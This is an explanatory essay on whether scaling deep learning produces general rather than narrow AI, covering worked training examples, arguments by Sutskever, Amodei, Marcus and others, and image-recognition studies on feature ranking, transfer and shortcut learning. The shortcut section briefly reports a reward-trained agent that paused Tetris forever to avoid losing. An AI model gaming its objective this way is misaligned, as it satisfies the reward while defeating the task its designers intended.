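# Whether scaling up deep learning produces general rather than narrow AI

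## The argument and its premises

In deep learning, a program with many adjustable numbers improves by working through examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. It became the best-known technique in artificial intelligence after 2012. Most early deep learning systems did one job, so a system that labelled photographs could not transcribe speech. People who forecast AI have disagreed ever since about whether making such systems much larger and training them on much more varied data will produce general intelligence or only more systems that each do one job.

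According to the argument, a large enough deep learning system will absorb vast and varied data and, in doing so, learn which features of the data matter for its goal. Together, these two abilities would amount to general rather than narrow intelligence. Each step needs its own support, because evidence for one is often not evidence for the next.

A narrow AI system is competent at one task, or a small family of tasks, and engineers must rebuild or retrain it for others. Forecasters use "strong AI" to mean a system with general ability across most intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Many call this "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. The philosopher John Searle, who introduced the term "strong AI" in 1980, used it for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind. A forecaster can predict a system with general ability and still reject Searle's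 thesis, because the forecast concerns only what the system can do.

### A network with six weights

Take a network that reads the state of two lamps and must output 1 when exactly one of them is lit, and 0 otherwise. Call the inputs x₁ and x₂, each equal to 1 for a lit lamp and 0 for a dark one. Two "hidden" units sit between the inputs and the output y:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

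y = h₁ + h₂

Every unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and adds up the results. The hidden units then turn any negative sum into zero. *Deep Learning Overview* (Choe, 2016), a set of university lecture slides, gives this weighted sum followed by a nonlinear function as the general pattern for neural networks. The two hidden units form one layer and the output unit forms another. There are six weights, four leading into the hidden layer (1, −1, −1 and 1) and two leading out of it (both 1).

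The hidden layer does what no single weighted sum of the inputs could. Suppose y = ax₁ + bx₂ + c. Two dark lamps must give 0, so c is 0. One lit lamp must give 1, so a and b are both 1. But then two lit lamps give 2, which is wrong. The hidden unit h₁ avoids this problem because it is active only when the left lamp is lit and the right one is dark. That combination is a feature, which is a property of the input that a network represents internally and uses in its output. A deep learning stack is a network of many such layers, each computing new features from the output of the layer below. Engineers train the stack as a whole.

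Nobody sets the weights of a real network by hand. Suppose the weight from h₁ to the output starts at 0.5 instead of 1. With only the left lamp lit, the network outputs 0.5 where the right answer is 1. Training needs a measure of error to reduce, called the loss, and the squared difference will do: (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25. Loss is one kind of objective, the general name for a quantity that training pushes up or down. (In reinforcement learning, which trains by reward for outcomes rather than by examples of correct output, the objective is the reward.) Gradient descent works out how steeply the loss changes with each weight and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

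new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. For the faulty weight the slope is 2 × (0.5 − 1) × h₁ = −1, so with η = 0.1 the weight rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Back-propagation extends this calculation to the layer below, where the weight from the left lamp to h₁ has a slope of −0.5 and rises from 1 to 1.05. The output is now 0.63 and the loss has fallen to about 0.14. The weight from h₂ to the output has not changed, because h₂ was zero and did not contribute to the error.

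The argument relies on gradient descent changing each weight in proportion to its effect on the objective. Training therefore strengthens the features that would reduce the loss most and leaves alone those that don't affect it.

### From scale to general ability

No single author set out the argument in full. The version below is a reconstruction from what several people wrote or said between 2014 and 2026, and not all of them would agree with every part of it.

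1. *Data assimilation.* A larger deep learning stack can turn more data, and more varied data, into better performance than a smaller one can.
2. *Feature prioritisation.* Training learns first, and represents best, the features that most improve the objective.
3. *Breadth.* When the data and the objective are broad enough, the features that most improve the objective are general ones, useful on many tasks, including tasks outside the training data.
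4. *Continuation.* These gains persist as models, data and computing power grow, and they persist far enough to matter.
5. *Conclusion.* A large enough stack, with broad enough data and a suitable objective, therefore has general ability.

| Step | Evidence that can test it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Data assimilation | Networks of several sizes, compared on the same growing body of data | Large networks stop improving where small ones do |
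| Feature prioritisation | Inspection of what units respond to, and of the order in which those responses appear | Networks build features that do little for the objective |
| Breadth | Tests of transfer, meaning improvement on one task that comes from training on another | Broad training yields many separate skills and no help with a new one |
| Continuation | Scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate loss or performance to model size, data or compute | Gains flatten well short of general ability |
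| Conclusion | Whole systems at work on many tasks, some of them unfamiliar | Large, broadly trained systems fail wherever the task is new |

A record score on one benchmark is evidence about data assimilation and little else. A smoothly falling loss is evidence about assimilation and continuation, but a model could get steadily better at its training objective without getting better at handling new problems. The argument depends most on breadth, which was the hardest step to test when people first made the argument, because nearly every network then learned from a single kind of data.

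### Ten layers and a tenth of a second

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski recalled in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) that computers in the 1980s could simulate only a few hundred model neurons with a single hidden layer, and that the big question was how far size and depth would improve performance. Ilya Sutskever, then at Google and later chief scientist of OpenAI, gave an answer in talks in 2014 and wrote it out in *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning* in January 2015. His argument starts from two conditions. A model must be powerful enough that some setting of its weights solves the problem, and it must be trainable, so that some procedure finds that setting.

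He argued from biology that deep networks are powerful. A human neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, so it can fire about ten times in a tenth of a second. Anything the brain does in that time therefore takes about ten sequential steps, however many neurons work in parallel. People can recognise a face or an object that fast. A ten-layer network also has ten sequential steps, so he concluded that a large one with the right weights "can do anything a human can in 0.1 seconds". The network would not have to be impossibly large, since the brain is not.

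Sutskever called this a plausible hypothesis and not a scientific fact, because real neurons might be much more or much less powerful than artificial ones. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes him for treating an artificial neuron as the computational equivalent of a biological one. The criticism is fair, but it affects the estimated number of layers more than the reasoning. If it takes five artificial layers to match one biological neuron, the argument calls for fifty layers instead of ten.

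A bigger limitation is that the argument covers only what people can do in a tenth of a second. That is long enough for perception, but planning a journey or proving a theorem takes more than ten neural steps. Perception is also all that Sutskever and his colleague Jeff Dean promised in the talks described in Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions*, where both admitted that the excitement rested on empirical results. Taken at face value, the ten-layer argument supports a very wide range of narrow systems, each with its own training set. Sutskever did see a way beyond this, telling the interviewer David Beyer in *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries* (2015) that depth gives a network its sequential steps, and that models able to take more steps should succeed at more tasks.

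Sutskever had less theory about trainability. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find good weights, and for some data sets it is infeasible to find even the best network with three hidden units. Sutskever suggested that it works in practice because real data contain easy correlations. In this account of feature prioritisation, the network first devotes some hidden units to the most "blatant" correlations, and those units then help it learn subtler ones. To test the idea he tried parity, the task of telling whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The two-lamp network solves the two-bit case. No weighted sum of the inputs correlates with the answer in parity, so the network has no easy correlation to start from. He got networks to learn parity for 25 and 29 bits, but never for 31.

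He added that someone else might manage it. Even so, the experiment shows that the second premise depends on a condition enthusiasts tend to overlook. Training favors features according to how much they help now, given the features the network already has. It does not reinforce a feature that would help only alongside others the network has yet to learn, so that feature may never appear.

Sutskever also made a counting argument about data. A network with N weights of 32 bits each is one of at most 2³²ᴺ possible networks. By a theorem he traces to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, once the number of training cases exceeds the logarithm of that count by a constant factor, every one of those networks has an error on new cases close to its error on the training cases. Data therefore need to grow only in proportion to the number of weights. But in the usual form of the bound, guaranteeing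 a gap of under ten percentage points takes about 1,100 examples per weight. The image-recognition network that Sutskever helped to build in 2012 had 60 million weights and about a million distinct training images, according to Gary Marcus's *Deep Learning* (2018). That is one image for every sixty weights, so the theorem cannot explain why the network worked. The guarantee also covers only new cases from the same source as the training data, so it does not support the breadth premise.

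### From perception to general intelligence

By June 2015, people were arguing that deep learning could lead to general AI. Commenters on LessWrong, an online forum with a long interest in AI, gave several reasons to think it differed from earlier methods. They said it could use far more computing power and learned its own rules of thumb, whereas older search programs needed people to supply them. They also pointed to its progress in vision, speech, language and the board game Go, where a network predicted expert players' moves 54 per cent of the time. Other commenters replied that statistical methods in general were just as versatile, and that the 54 per cent figure meant little without a comparison. Even the optimists mostly described deep learning as only part of what general AI would need.

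Jacob Cannell (2015) went further in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. He argued that the brain is a general learner rather than the collection of specialised, separately evolved modules that evolutionary psychologists often describe. On his account, the brain starts with a weak bias over possible models, an initial utility function (roughly, an objective) and a learning procedure, and nearly everything else comes from experience. His best evidence came from researchers who reported in *Nature* in 2000 that they had rerouted the visual nerves of ferrets into the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That tissue developed the characteristic features of visual cortex and worked for seeing, though less well than normal visual cortex. Blind people who navigate by echoes also process those echoes largely in "visual" cortex.

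If one procedure produces all these abilities, then the training data determines what a learner becomes. Cannell wrote that a universal learner trained on images becomes a visual system, one trained on speech becomes a speech recogniser, and one trained on the real world in something like a human body becomes something like a human mind. He noted that a single graphics chip could already run a network of about 10 million neurons and 10 billion connections. The brain has roughly 10,000 times as many of each, and he thought a large organisation might soon be able to run a network of that size.

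A critic replied beneath the article that specialised regions sit in much the same places in every human brain, that damage to one region can remove a single ability such as recognising faces, and that many newborn mammals show complex behaviour straight away. Cannell answered that damage to hardware also destroys learned software, which is true but does not explain the newborn mammals. The critic also made a stronger point, that deep networks needed a million sentence pairs to translate poorly, or days of continuous play to master an Atari game, while people need far less. So even if the brain is a general learner, gradient descent on a layered network may be a much worse one. Cannell's account still gives a reason to take the breadth premise seriously. It also explains why the networks of 2015 were narrow without assuming that the method was, because each was trained on data covering only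 a small part of the world.

Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made breadth an explicit requirement in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He dates it to 2017, though he also remembers that GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT language model, had just come out, which would put it in 2018. Patel (2026), in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, recorded him restating it in February 2026. Clever new techniques matter little, in Amodei's view, and a handful of other things matter a great deal. He thinks he listed seven:

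1. the amount of raw compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations;
2. the quantity of data;
3. the quality of the data and the breadth of their distribution;
4. the length of training;
5. an objective that can keep scaling, whether predicting text or earning a reward;
6. and 7. normalisation and conditioning, techniques that keep the arithmetic stable as the network grows.

Compute, data quantity and training time belong to the assimilation and continuation premises. The third and fifth items are the breadth premise, and numerical stability is what Sutskever called trainability. As evidence for breadth, Amodei told Patel that OpenAI's GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of fiction and carried over poorly to other text, and that generalisation began only when GPT-2 was trained on a wide range of internet text. When he first saw the effects of scaling in 2019, he gave the hypothesis about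 even odds.

### The early opposition

In June 2015, one LessWrong commenter took the "outside view", forecasting from how similar cases had turned out without discussing mechanisms. The commenter predicted that deep learning would do exactly as well at producing AGI as every previous new approach to AI had, and that in ten years it would be one more chapter in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook.

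Enthusiasts for earlier methods also had detailed reasons to believe that their method was special. When programs began to beat strong players at draughts and chess, an observer could have concluded that searching through possible moves was the core of intelligence and that the rest was engineering. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the related point in the 2015 Edge collection that a chess program that outplays every human has performance without competence, since it does not know that it is playing chess or what playing is. He then applied this point to deep learning.

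A track record of this kind gives sensible starting odds, but it rests on a few cases and can't show which premise fails. It also can't account for a method that keeps improving as computers do, which is the feature the optimists in the thread pointed to. Deep learning was still an active field when the ten years ended in June 2025. Eight months later, Amodei told Patel that pretraining, the first and broadest phase of training language models, was still bringing gains.

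Sarah Constantin, a mathematician, argued in 2017 that larger versions of existing networks would not reach strong AI because they learn percepts and not concepts. She defined a percept as a cluster of data points that resemble one another on some measure, whereas a concept still applies when the data change. Someone who has the concept "man" can still recognise men when images change from 64 by 64 pixels to 128 by 128, and so can reason from "all men are mortal" to a particular man. Such reasoning needs statements about "all" and "some", which require a set of objects that they apply to. She said nobody knew how to assign probabilities to such statements consistently, and therefore nobody knew how to do it with a neural network, which is a restricted kind of probability model. She thought networks recognised images well partly because their designers already understood much about how vision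 works.

Constantin's description of the gap is more convincing than the conclusion she draws from it. Training might find a method for handling concepts even though researchers cannot write one down, and the feature-prioritisation premise is that it can. She acknowledged that a network might form a representation of chairs and tables "under the hood", but said she was sceptical, much as she doubted that piling up biological data would produce a cure for cancer by accident. A network that reliably reasoned with "all" and "some" about new objects, as mathematical proof requires, would be evidence against her view.

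Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, supported his argument with experiments. He had already complained, in Edge's *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions*, that the field was at a local maximum, pursuing easy gains in the wrong direction. His 2018 paper lists ten limits of deep learning and concludes that reaching AGI requires combining it with other techniques. Marcus accepted that layered networks can represent almost any mapping from inputs to outputs, and wrote that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for anything else. But data are finite, so a network must generalise, either by interpolating between known examples or by extrapolating beyond them. He argued that networks are good at the first but not the second.

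One of his examples comes from a reading test in which a system must find the words in a passage that answer a question. Robin Jia and Percy Liang added an irrelevant sentence to the passages, such as an invented one about a quarterback in a different bowl game. Average accuracy across sixteen models fell from 75 to 36 per cent. The models had learned shallow features that worked on the original test.

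This argument uses the second premise against the conclusion. Marcus and the optimists can agree that training favours whatever improves the objective. Marcus expects that to be a shortcut, because a shortcut is usually the easiest feature to learn that works. The optimists expect shortcuts to stop helping once the data are varied enough, since a trick that works on one kind of passage fails on another. The results Marcus collected came from narrowly trained networks, so they show that shortcuts are common in such networks but don't establish what effect broader training has.

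Marcus's complaint about how much data deep learning needs now holds only in part. He wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition, whereas a person who hears that a "schmister" is a sister between the ages of 10 and 21 can use the word at once. Language models later gained such a mechanism through in-context learning, which means picking up a task from instructions or examples in the input, with no change to the weights. Amodei described to Patel an early model that continued the pattern in a list of house prices and floor areas it had not seen before. Training itself still requires a great deal of data. Amodei granted that models read trillions of words, far more than a person hears, and called this a real puzzle. He suggested that training does some of what evolution did for human brains, and that the difference may not matter much in the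 end. That is a reasonable guess about the cause, but he offered no measurement to support it.

### Three claims about scale

These writers disagree less than it appears, because people often run three different claims together.

The boldest claim is that scaling up existing learning methods, with suitable data and objectives, is enough to produce general intelligence. This is the scaling hypothesis, and Gwern Branwen's essay on the language model GPT-3, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, is named after it. It predicts that the same method, run with ten or a hundred times the compute, will keep improving on unfamiliar tasks as well as familiar ones, without needing new ideas. Constantin and Marcus both deny the hypothesis.

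Someone can deny that scale is sufficient for general AI and still hold that it is necessary. If it is necessary, no small system will be general, whatever its design, and good ideas will often look like failures until computers are powerful enough to make them work. Sutskever attributed the disappointments of earlier decades partly to networks that were too tiny to do anything well. A small system with general ability would refute the claim that scale is necessary, but a large system's failure to become general would not. Evidence that small networks fail does not count against Marcus, because none of his ten limits conflicts with that claim.

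The remaining possibility is that scale and new methods each make the other more useful. Progress should then be uneven, with each new method producing rapid gains that slow until the next one arrives. By April 2023 Sutskever himself was describing progress in terms closer to this view. In Stanford eCorner's *The Future of Deep Learning* (2023), he said that a great deal of progress had come from scaling, most visibly between GPT-1 and GPT-3, but that things would change a little and improvements in many areas would keep the field moving.

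Sufficiency is hard to tell apart from the joint claim because the word "existing" can be read broadly or narrowly. Two of Amodei's seven factors are techniques for numerical stability, which themselves had to be invented. He regards the later addition of reinforcement learning to language models as part of the same hypothesis, but a defender of the joint claim would call it a new method. Constantin's essay distinguishes major advances, such as neural networks and back-propagation, from minor ones, which are particular designs such as the convolutional networks used for images. Some people she had spoken to thought that strong AI would not need even a minor advance, which is sufficiency in its strict form. A looser version, which allows minor advances but rules out major ones, is much easier to defend.

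Nearly every celebrated system since 2012 has been both larger than its predecessor and different in design, so its success fits equally well with the claim that scale is enough and the claim that scale and design changes are needed together. Distinguishing these claims requires comparing the same method at several sizes, or several methods at the same size.

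## How image-recognition networks rank features by usefulness

In 2012 a neural network won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and within a year or two most computer-vision researchers had switched to deep learning. The network was unusually large for its time and learned its features from data, but it was still narrow, because it could only sort photographs into 1,000 categories.

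### The 2012 ImageNet result

Most computer vision researchers had believed that people must design vision systems by hand, using detailed knowledge of the task. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) instead trained a network to learn the features itself. They used ImageNet, a collection of over 15 million photographs labelled by online workers. The ImageNet contest used about 1.2 million of these for training. A system could offer five labels for each test image, and its answer counted as an error if none of the five was correct.

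Their entry had an error rate of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up, which combined several classifiers trained on hand-designed image measurements. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the whole ImageNet collection. A single network trained only on the contest images had an error rate of 18.2 per cent, still eight points below the runner-up's.

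That network had eight layers of weights, 650,000 units and 60 million weights. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards and went through the images about 90 times. The first five layers were convolutional, which means each applied the same small patch of weights at every position in the image. This design builds in the assumptions that a pattern worth detecting in one part of an image is worth detecting in another and that nearby pixels are related. So the designers supplied some knowledge of images, though they did not choose the features.

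The first layer of Krizhevsky and colleagues' network learned to detect edges at various angles and blobs of colour. In the last hidden layer, photographs of elephants in different poses produced similar activity even though their pixels did not match. Depth also mattered, since removing any one of the middle layers reduced accuracy by about two percentage points, although no convolutional layer held more than 1 per cent of the weights. The researchers wrote that all their experiments suggested the results would improve with faster graphics cards and bigger datasets.

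### How credit passes down the stack

A weight in the first layer is seven layers away from the answer. Back-propagation finds its effect on the loss by working from the top down:

1. For each category, subtract the probability the network gave from the right answer (1 for the correct category, 0 for the others). The result is that output's error.
2. For each unit in the layer below, multiply every output's error by the weight that connects the unit to that output, and add up the results. The total is the unit's credit.
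3. Repeat for the next layer down, using the credits just calculated in place of the errors. A unit that was at zero for this image gets no credit and passes none on.
4. Change each weight in proportion to the credit of the unit it leads to, multiplied by the activity of the unit it comes from.

Suppose the image shows a cat, and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.4 and "truck" 0.6. The errors are +0.6 and −0.6. A hidden unit with a weight of 0.8 to "cat" and −0.3 to "truck" gets a credit of 0.8 × 0.6 + (−0.3) × (−0.6) = 0.66, so training makes it respond more strongly to images like this one. A unit with a weight of 0.5 to both outputs gets 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. Despite its strong connections, it doesn't help tell cats from trucks, so training on this image doesn't change its incoming weights.

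Lower layers learn to compute features that the layers above can use. Training reinforces an edge detector through every higher unit that uses edges, whether that unit responds to whiskers or wheels. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton attribute the success of deep networks to this reuse, with each layer combining the features below it in many ways to make more abstract ones. They note that deep networks often handle new cases better than shallow ones with the same number of weights.

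The procedure is also somewhat circular. It credits a lower feature only if the layer above already gives that feature some weight, and raising the weight helps only if the feature is already active. The feature and its weight therefore have to grow together from small random values.

### The mathematics of the ranking

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how this joint growth proceeds in a linear network, whose units add up their weighted inputs and do nothing else. Consider a single feature. A weight a carries it from the input to the hidden layer, and a weight b carries it on to the output, so the network as a whole uses it with strength u = ab. Let s measure how strongly the feature predicts the target in the training data. The loss is then ½(s − ab)², which is lowest when u equals s. With very small steps, gradient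 descent gives

da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

Each weight grows in proportion to the other, as the credit rule requires. The product rule of calculus gives du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). If a and b start out equal they stay equal, so a² + b² is the same as 2ab, and

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Growth is slow at first because u is small and the feature receives little credit. Most of the learning then happens in a short period, before growth slows again because s − u is small and little error remains.

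Solving the equation for the time at which a feature reaches half its final strength, from a starting value u₀, gives

t = (1/2s) × ln((s − u₀)/u₀)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the learning rate sets the unit of time. If two features both start at 0.01, the one with s = 4 reaches half its final strength at about t = 0.75, and the one with s = 1 at about t = 2.3. At t = 0.75 the weaker feature has reached only 4 per cent of its final strength, so for a while the network relies almost entirely on the stronger one.

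This order of learning comes from depth. In a network with a single layer of weights, a feature starting from zero has strength s(1 − e⁻ᵗ) at time t, so every feature reaches half its final strength s at t = 0.69, however large s is. Adding a second layer doesn't change what a linear network can compute, but it makes the network learn strong features first. Saxe and colleagues also showed that if the hidden layer has fewer units than there are features to learn, training settles on the strongest features and drops the rest.

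Since s measures how well a feature predicts the target, changing the target changes the ranking. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses the example of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The canary and the salmon can both move, and each of the four items also has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). The network receives an item's name and must output its properties. The table applies the formulas to this example with three targets, again starting from 0.01.

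| What the network must output | s for "is an animal" | Half strength at | s for "canary or salmon" | Half strength at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five properties | 1.73 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Only the four individual properties | 1 | 2.3 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Only whether the item can move | 1.41 | 1.7 | 0 | never |

When the target includes all five properties, the network learns what the animals have in common before it learns what separates them. If the target leaves out movement, the network no longer learns the common features first. If movement is the only target, the difference between a canary and a salmon isn't useful, so the network never learns it.

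The same arithmetic gives some support to the breadth premise that broad training favours general features. Suppose the two animals share k properties instead of one. The strength of "is an animal" becomes √(1 + 2k), which is 3 when k is 4, while the strength of "canary or salmon" stays at 1. Each additional output that depends on a shared feature moves that feature up the ranking. A network trained to predict many different things will therefore tend to learn first what most of them have in common.

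The theory is limited because a linear network cannot solve even the two-lamp problem, and the equation for u assumes uncorrelated inputs. Saxe and colleagues found that a nonlinear network followed similar curves on the same task, but they warned that this probably depends on the problem. A review, *Neural networks* (2023), reports that training choices that work well for deep linear models also work well for nonlinear ones. The formula is also consistent with Sutskever's trouble with parity, where s is zero for every feature a linear network could start from.

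### Predicting a label or predicting the whole input

Like the network that only has to report movement, an image classifier has to output only a little information about its input. Bengio and colleagues point out that a label for one of N categories carries at most log₂(N) bits, or about 10 bits for 1,000 categories. The 2012 network took in 150,528 numbers per image. It could discard nearly everything in a photograph that did not help it choose among the categories, including how many animals there were and what they were doing.

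A network that has to predict the whole input cannot drop a feature without adding to its error. Bengio and colleagues therefore favour training in which a network fills in hidden parts of its data. The hidden parts serve as the targets, so nobody has to label the data.

However, a network may have to keep a feature without ranking it highly. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, split small photographs into components, ordered by how much of the variation between pixels each component explains. A classifier given only the top components, which explain 90 per cent of the variation, reached 45 per cent accuracy, while one given only the bottom components, which explain 20 per cent, reached 55 per cent. Networks trained to reproduce images learned the top components first and the more informative ones last, because their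 error was measured in pixels and a large patch of background affects that error more than the outline of an ear does.

Two networks that reproduced images equally well could also differ greatly in how useful their features were for recognition, with accuracy on a ten-category test ranging from 50 to almost 90 per cent. Balestriero and LeCun proved that training a network to fill in hidden parts of an image can help, whereas adding the usual kind of random noise does not. So a broad target is not enough for the argument. Missing something important must also produce a large error on that target, and with raw pixels it often does not.

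### Reusing features on other tasks

If training produces general features, a network should be able to reuse them for a task it did not train on. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues tested this layer by layer in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), using a network much like the 2012 one. They divided ImageNet's 1,000 categories at random into two halves and trained a network on each. Then they copied the lowest layers of one network, froze them, and trained new upper layers on the other half of the categories. As a control, they did the same without switching halves.

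The bottom two layers transferred almost perfectly. Accuracy fell as the researchers copied more layers, and a control experiment let them separate two causes. In the middle of the network, neighbouring layers had adapted to each other so closely that training new upper layers could not restore the way they worked together, even on the original task. Near the top, the features had become specific to the original categories.

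Features also transferred better when the tasks were more alike. With all seven lower layers copied, accuracy fell by 8 per cent between the random halves, but by 25 per cent when one half contained man-made things and the other natural ones. Features from the less similar task still worked better than random weights, which performed close to chance once three or more layers were random.

When Yosinski and colleagues let the copied layers keep learning, the networks outperformed ones trained on the new task from scratch by an average of 1.6 percentage points. The benefit remained after 450,000 further training steps. Extra training time does not explain it, because control networks trained for just as long on only one half of the data showed no such gain. This is the kind of transfer the breadth premise requires, but the gain is small and both tasks consist of naming objects in photographs.

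### Three hundred million images

For five years after the 2012 contest, researchers built larger networks but kept training them on about a million images. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017), Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues used 300 million images from a Google dataset with 18,291 categories. Software had assigned the labels, and about a fifth of them were wrong. Training a 101-layer network for only four passes through the data took two months on 50 graphics cards.

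They then adapted the network to other visual tasks. Scores are out of 100, and higher is better.

| Task | Trained first on ImageNet | Trained first on 300 million images | Trained first on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding objects (COCO test) | 34.3 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
| Finding objects (PASCAL VOC test) | 76.3 | 81.4 | 81.3 |
| Labelling each pixel by object | 73.6 | 75.3 | 76.5 |
| Locating people's joints | 62.4 | 64.8 | 64.4 |

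More data helped on every task, despite the bad labels. Sun and colleagues also trained on random samples of 10, 30 and 100 million images and found that performance on finding objects and labelling pixels rose with the logarithm of the number of images. Each tenfold increase in data produced roughly the same gain, so each further point required far more images than the last. (Later work on language models describes such trends with power laws of loss.) The researchers chose their training settings from experience with a million images, so better settings might have produced larger gains.

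The study also tested the data-assimilation premise by training networks of several sizes. Switching from ImageNet to the larger dataset raised the COCO score of a 50-layer network by 1.87 points and that of a 152-layer network by 3 points. An earlier team had trained on 100 million images and found that object-detection performance leveled off. Sun and colleagues attributed this mainly to that team's smaller networks, although its images were also less varied and its labels noisier.

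Training on more categories made little difference. With 30 million images in each case, a network trained on about 1,000 categories scored 31.2 on the COCO test, and one trained on all 18,000 scored 31.9. Reasoning from shared properties, we would expect the broader target to help more than that. One likely reason it didn't is that learning to name thousands more types of vehicle and animal takes much the same features as naming the first few hundred.

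None of these networks became general. Engineers reused the networks' features, but for each new task they had to attach new upper layers and train them on labelled examples of that task.

### When the most useful feature is the wrong one

How an image-recognition network ranks features depends on what predicts the target in its training data, which may not be what its designers had in mind. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails when conditions change. For example, networks that recognise cows well on grass can miss a cow on a beach. Another system detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and to use that hospital's pneumonia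 rate in its predictions.

In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures arranged the same way. When the shapes swapped positions, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned location instead of shape. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the intended feature. A convolutional network would not have made this mistake, since its design makes location hard to use.

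Back-propagation makes such mistakes worse because it adjusts units based on the error that remains. If grass already makes the network nearly certain of "cow", little error remains to strengthen a unit that detects the animal's shape. Geirhos and colleagues note that the usual loss for classifiers encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. Agents trained by reward have a similar problem. For example, one learned to pause Tetris forever to avoid losing.

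One well-known finding, that these networks tend to classify images by texture while people go by shape, has not held up so well. It came from images that blended the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, went by texture in 70 to 80 per cent of trials. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the blended images also spread the texture over the background, which gives it an unfair advantage. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28 per cent when they cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which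 destroys small local shapes. People kept 76 per cent when the pieces were shuffled. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also finds that the blended-image test overstates ResNet-50's reliance on texture, at 0.77 against 0.49 on a revised test.

So the network did rely too heavily on one kind of feature, local shape. Burgert and colleagues also found that a modern training procedure raised ResNet-50's score on the shuffled images from 28 to 62 per cent without changing the network's design. Changing the training target can have a similar effect. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), networks trained with added guidance from language relied less on texture and more on shape than ordinary ones. That result also comes from blended images, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

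### Whether scale removes shortcuts

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues doubted that more data would remove shortcuts, as optimists about scale hope it will. They argued that even very large and varied datasets keep systematic biases that exist in the world, such as cows usually standing on grass.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public models that learn to match images with captions. The models had 63 million to 3.6 billion weights and had trained on 13 million to 12.8 billion images. In one test, the models had to identify a person's hair colour, and gender could serve as a shortcut because few blond people in the pictures were men. In a harder test, they had to classify a car as a city or country type, and both the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, could serve as shortcuts.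 Each model's score was its accuracy on the combination it handled worst, for example a country car in a city street beside a traffic light.

| Correlation with | Ordinary ImageNet accuracy | Hair colour, worst group | Car type, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were better at ordinary recognition but hardly any better at resisting two shortcuts at once. Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size and found that, on average, the larger ones scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet and 4.2 points lower on the car test. The car test results varied widely, and about half the comparisons showed a gain, so we can't conclude that size does harm, though there is no sign that it helps either.

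The quality and quantity of training data both mattered. Models trained on a carefully filtered set of about two billion images averaged 78.7 per cent on the car test, compared with 54.1 per cent for models trained on an unfiltered set of similar size. Differences in model design may explain some of that gap, but models of the same design also did better with larger and better-filtered datasets. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites supporting research, which found that reliance on misleading features depended more on the training data than on the training method. It also cites a finding that more accurate models rely less on backgrounds, which fits the hair-colour results better than the car test results.

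The linear theory may explain why size and data have different effects. A larger network has room for more features, but s depends only on the data and the target, so a shortcut that ranks first in a small network will also rank first in a large one. Lowering its rank requires training data with enough cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. This makes the breadth premise harder to satisfy, since billions of images from the same biased source may contain too few such cases.

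Models that answer questions about images in words also rely on misleading patterns. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes tests of 15 such models on 124 misleading patterns found in real images, and even the best models of the time were often misled by them. Further training on artificial examples helped the models avoid errors from patterns that were new to them, so they had learned something more general than a list of exceptions, but it also lowered their overall performance. Some loss is to be expected, because grass is real evidence of a cow in most photographs, and a model that gives it less weight will get some ordinary pictures wrong.

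## Game-playing networks that pursued goals but stayed narrow

An image classifier learns from a correct label for every photograph, but a program that learns a game has only its score to learn from, and the score may come long after the moves that earned it. Between 2013 and 2020 the London company DeepMind built three well-known systems that learned this way. Each used a single design for many games, but DeepMind trained a new network from scratch for each game.

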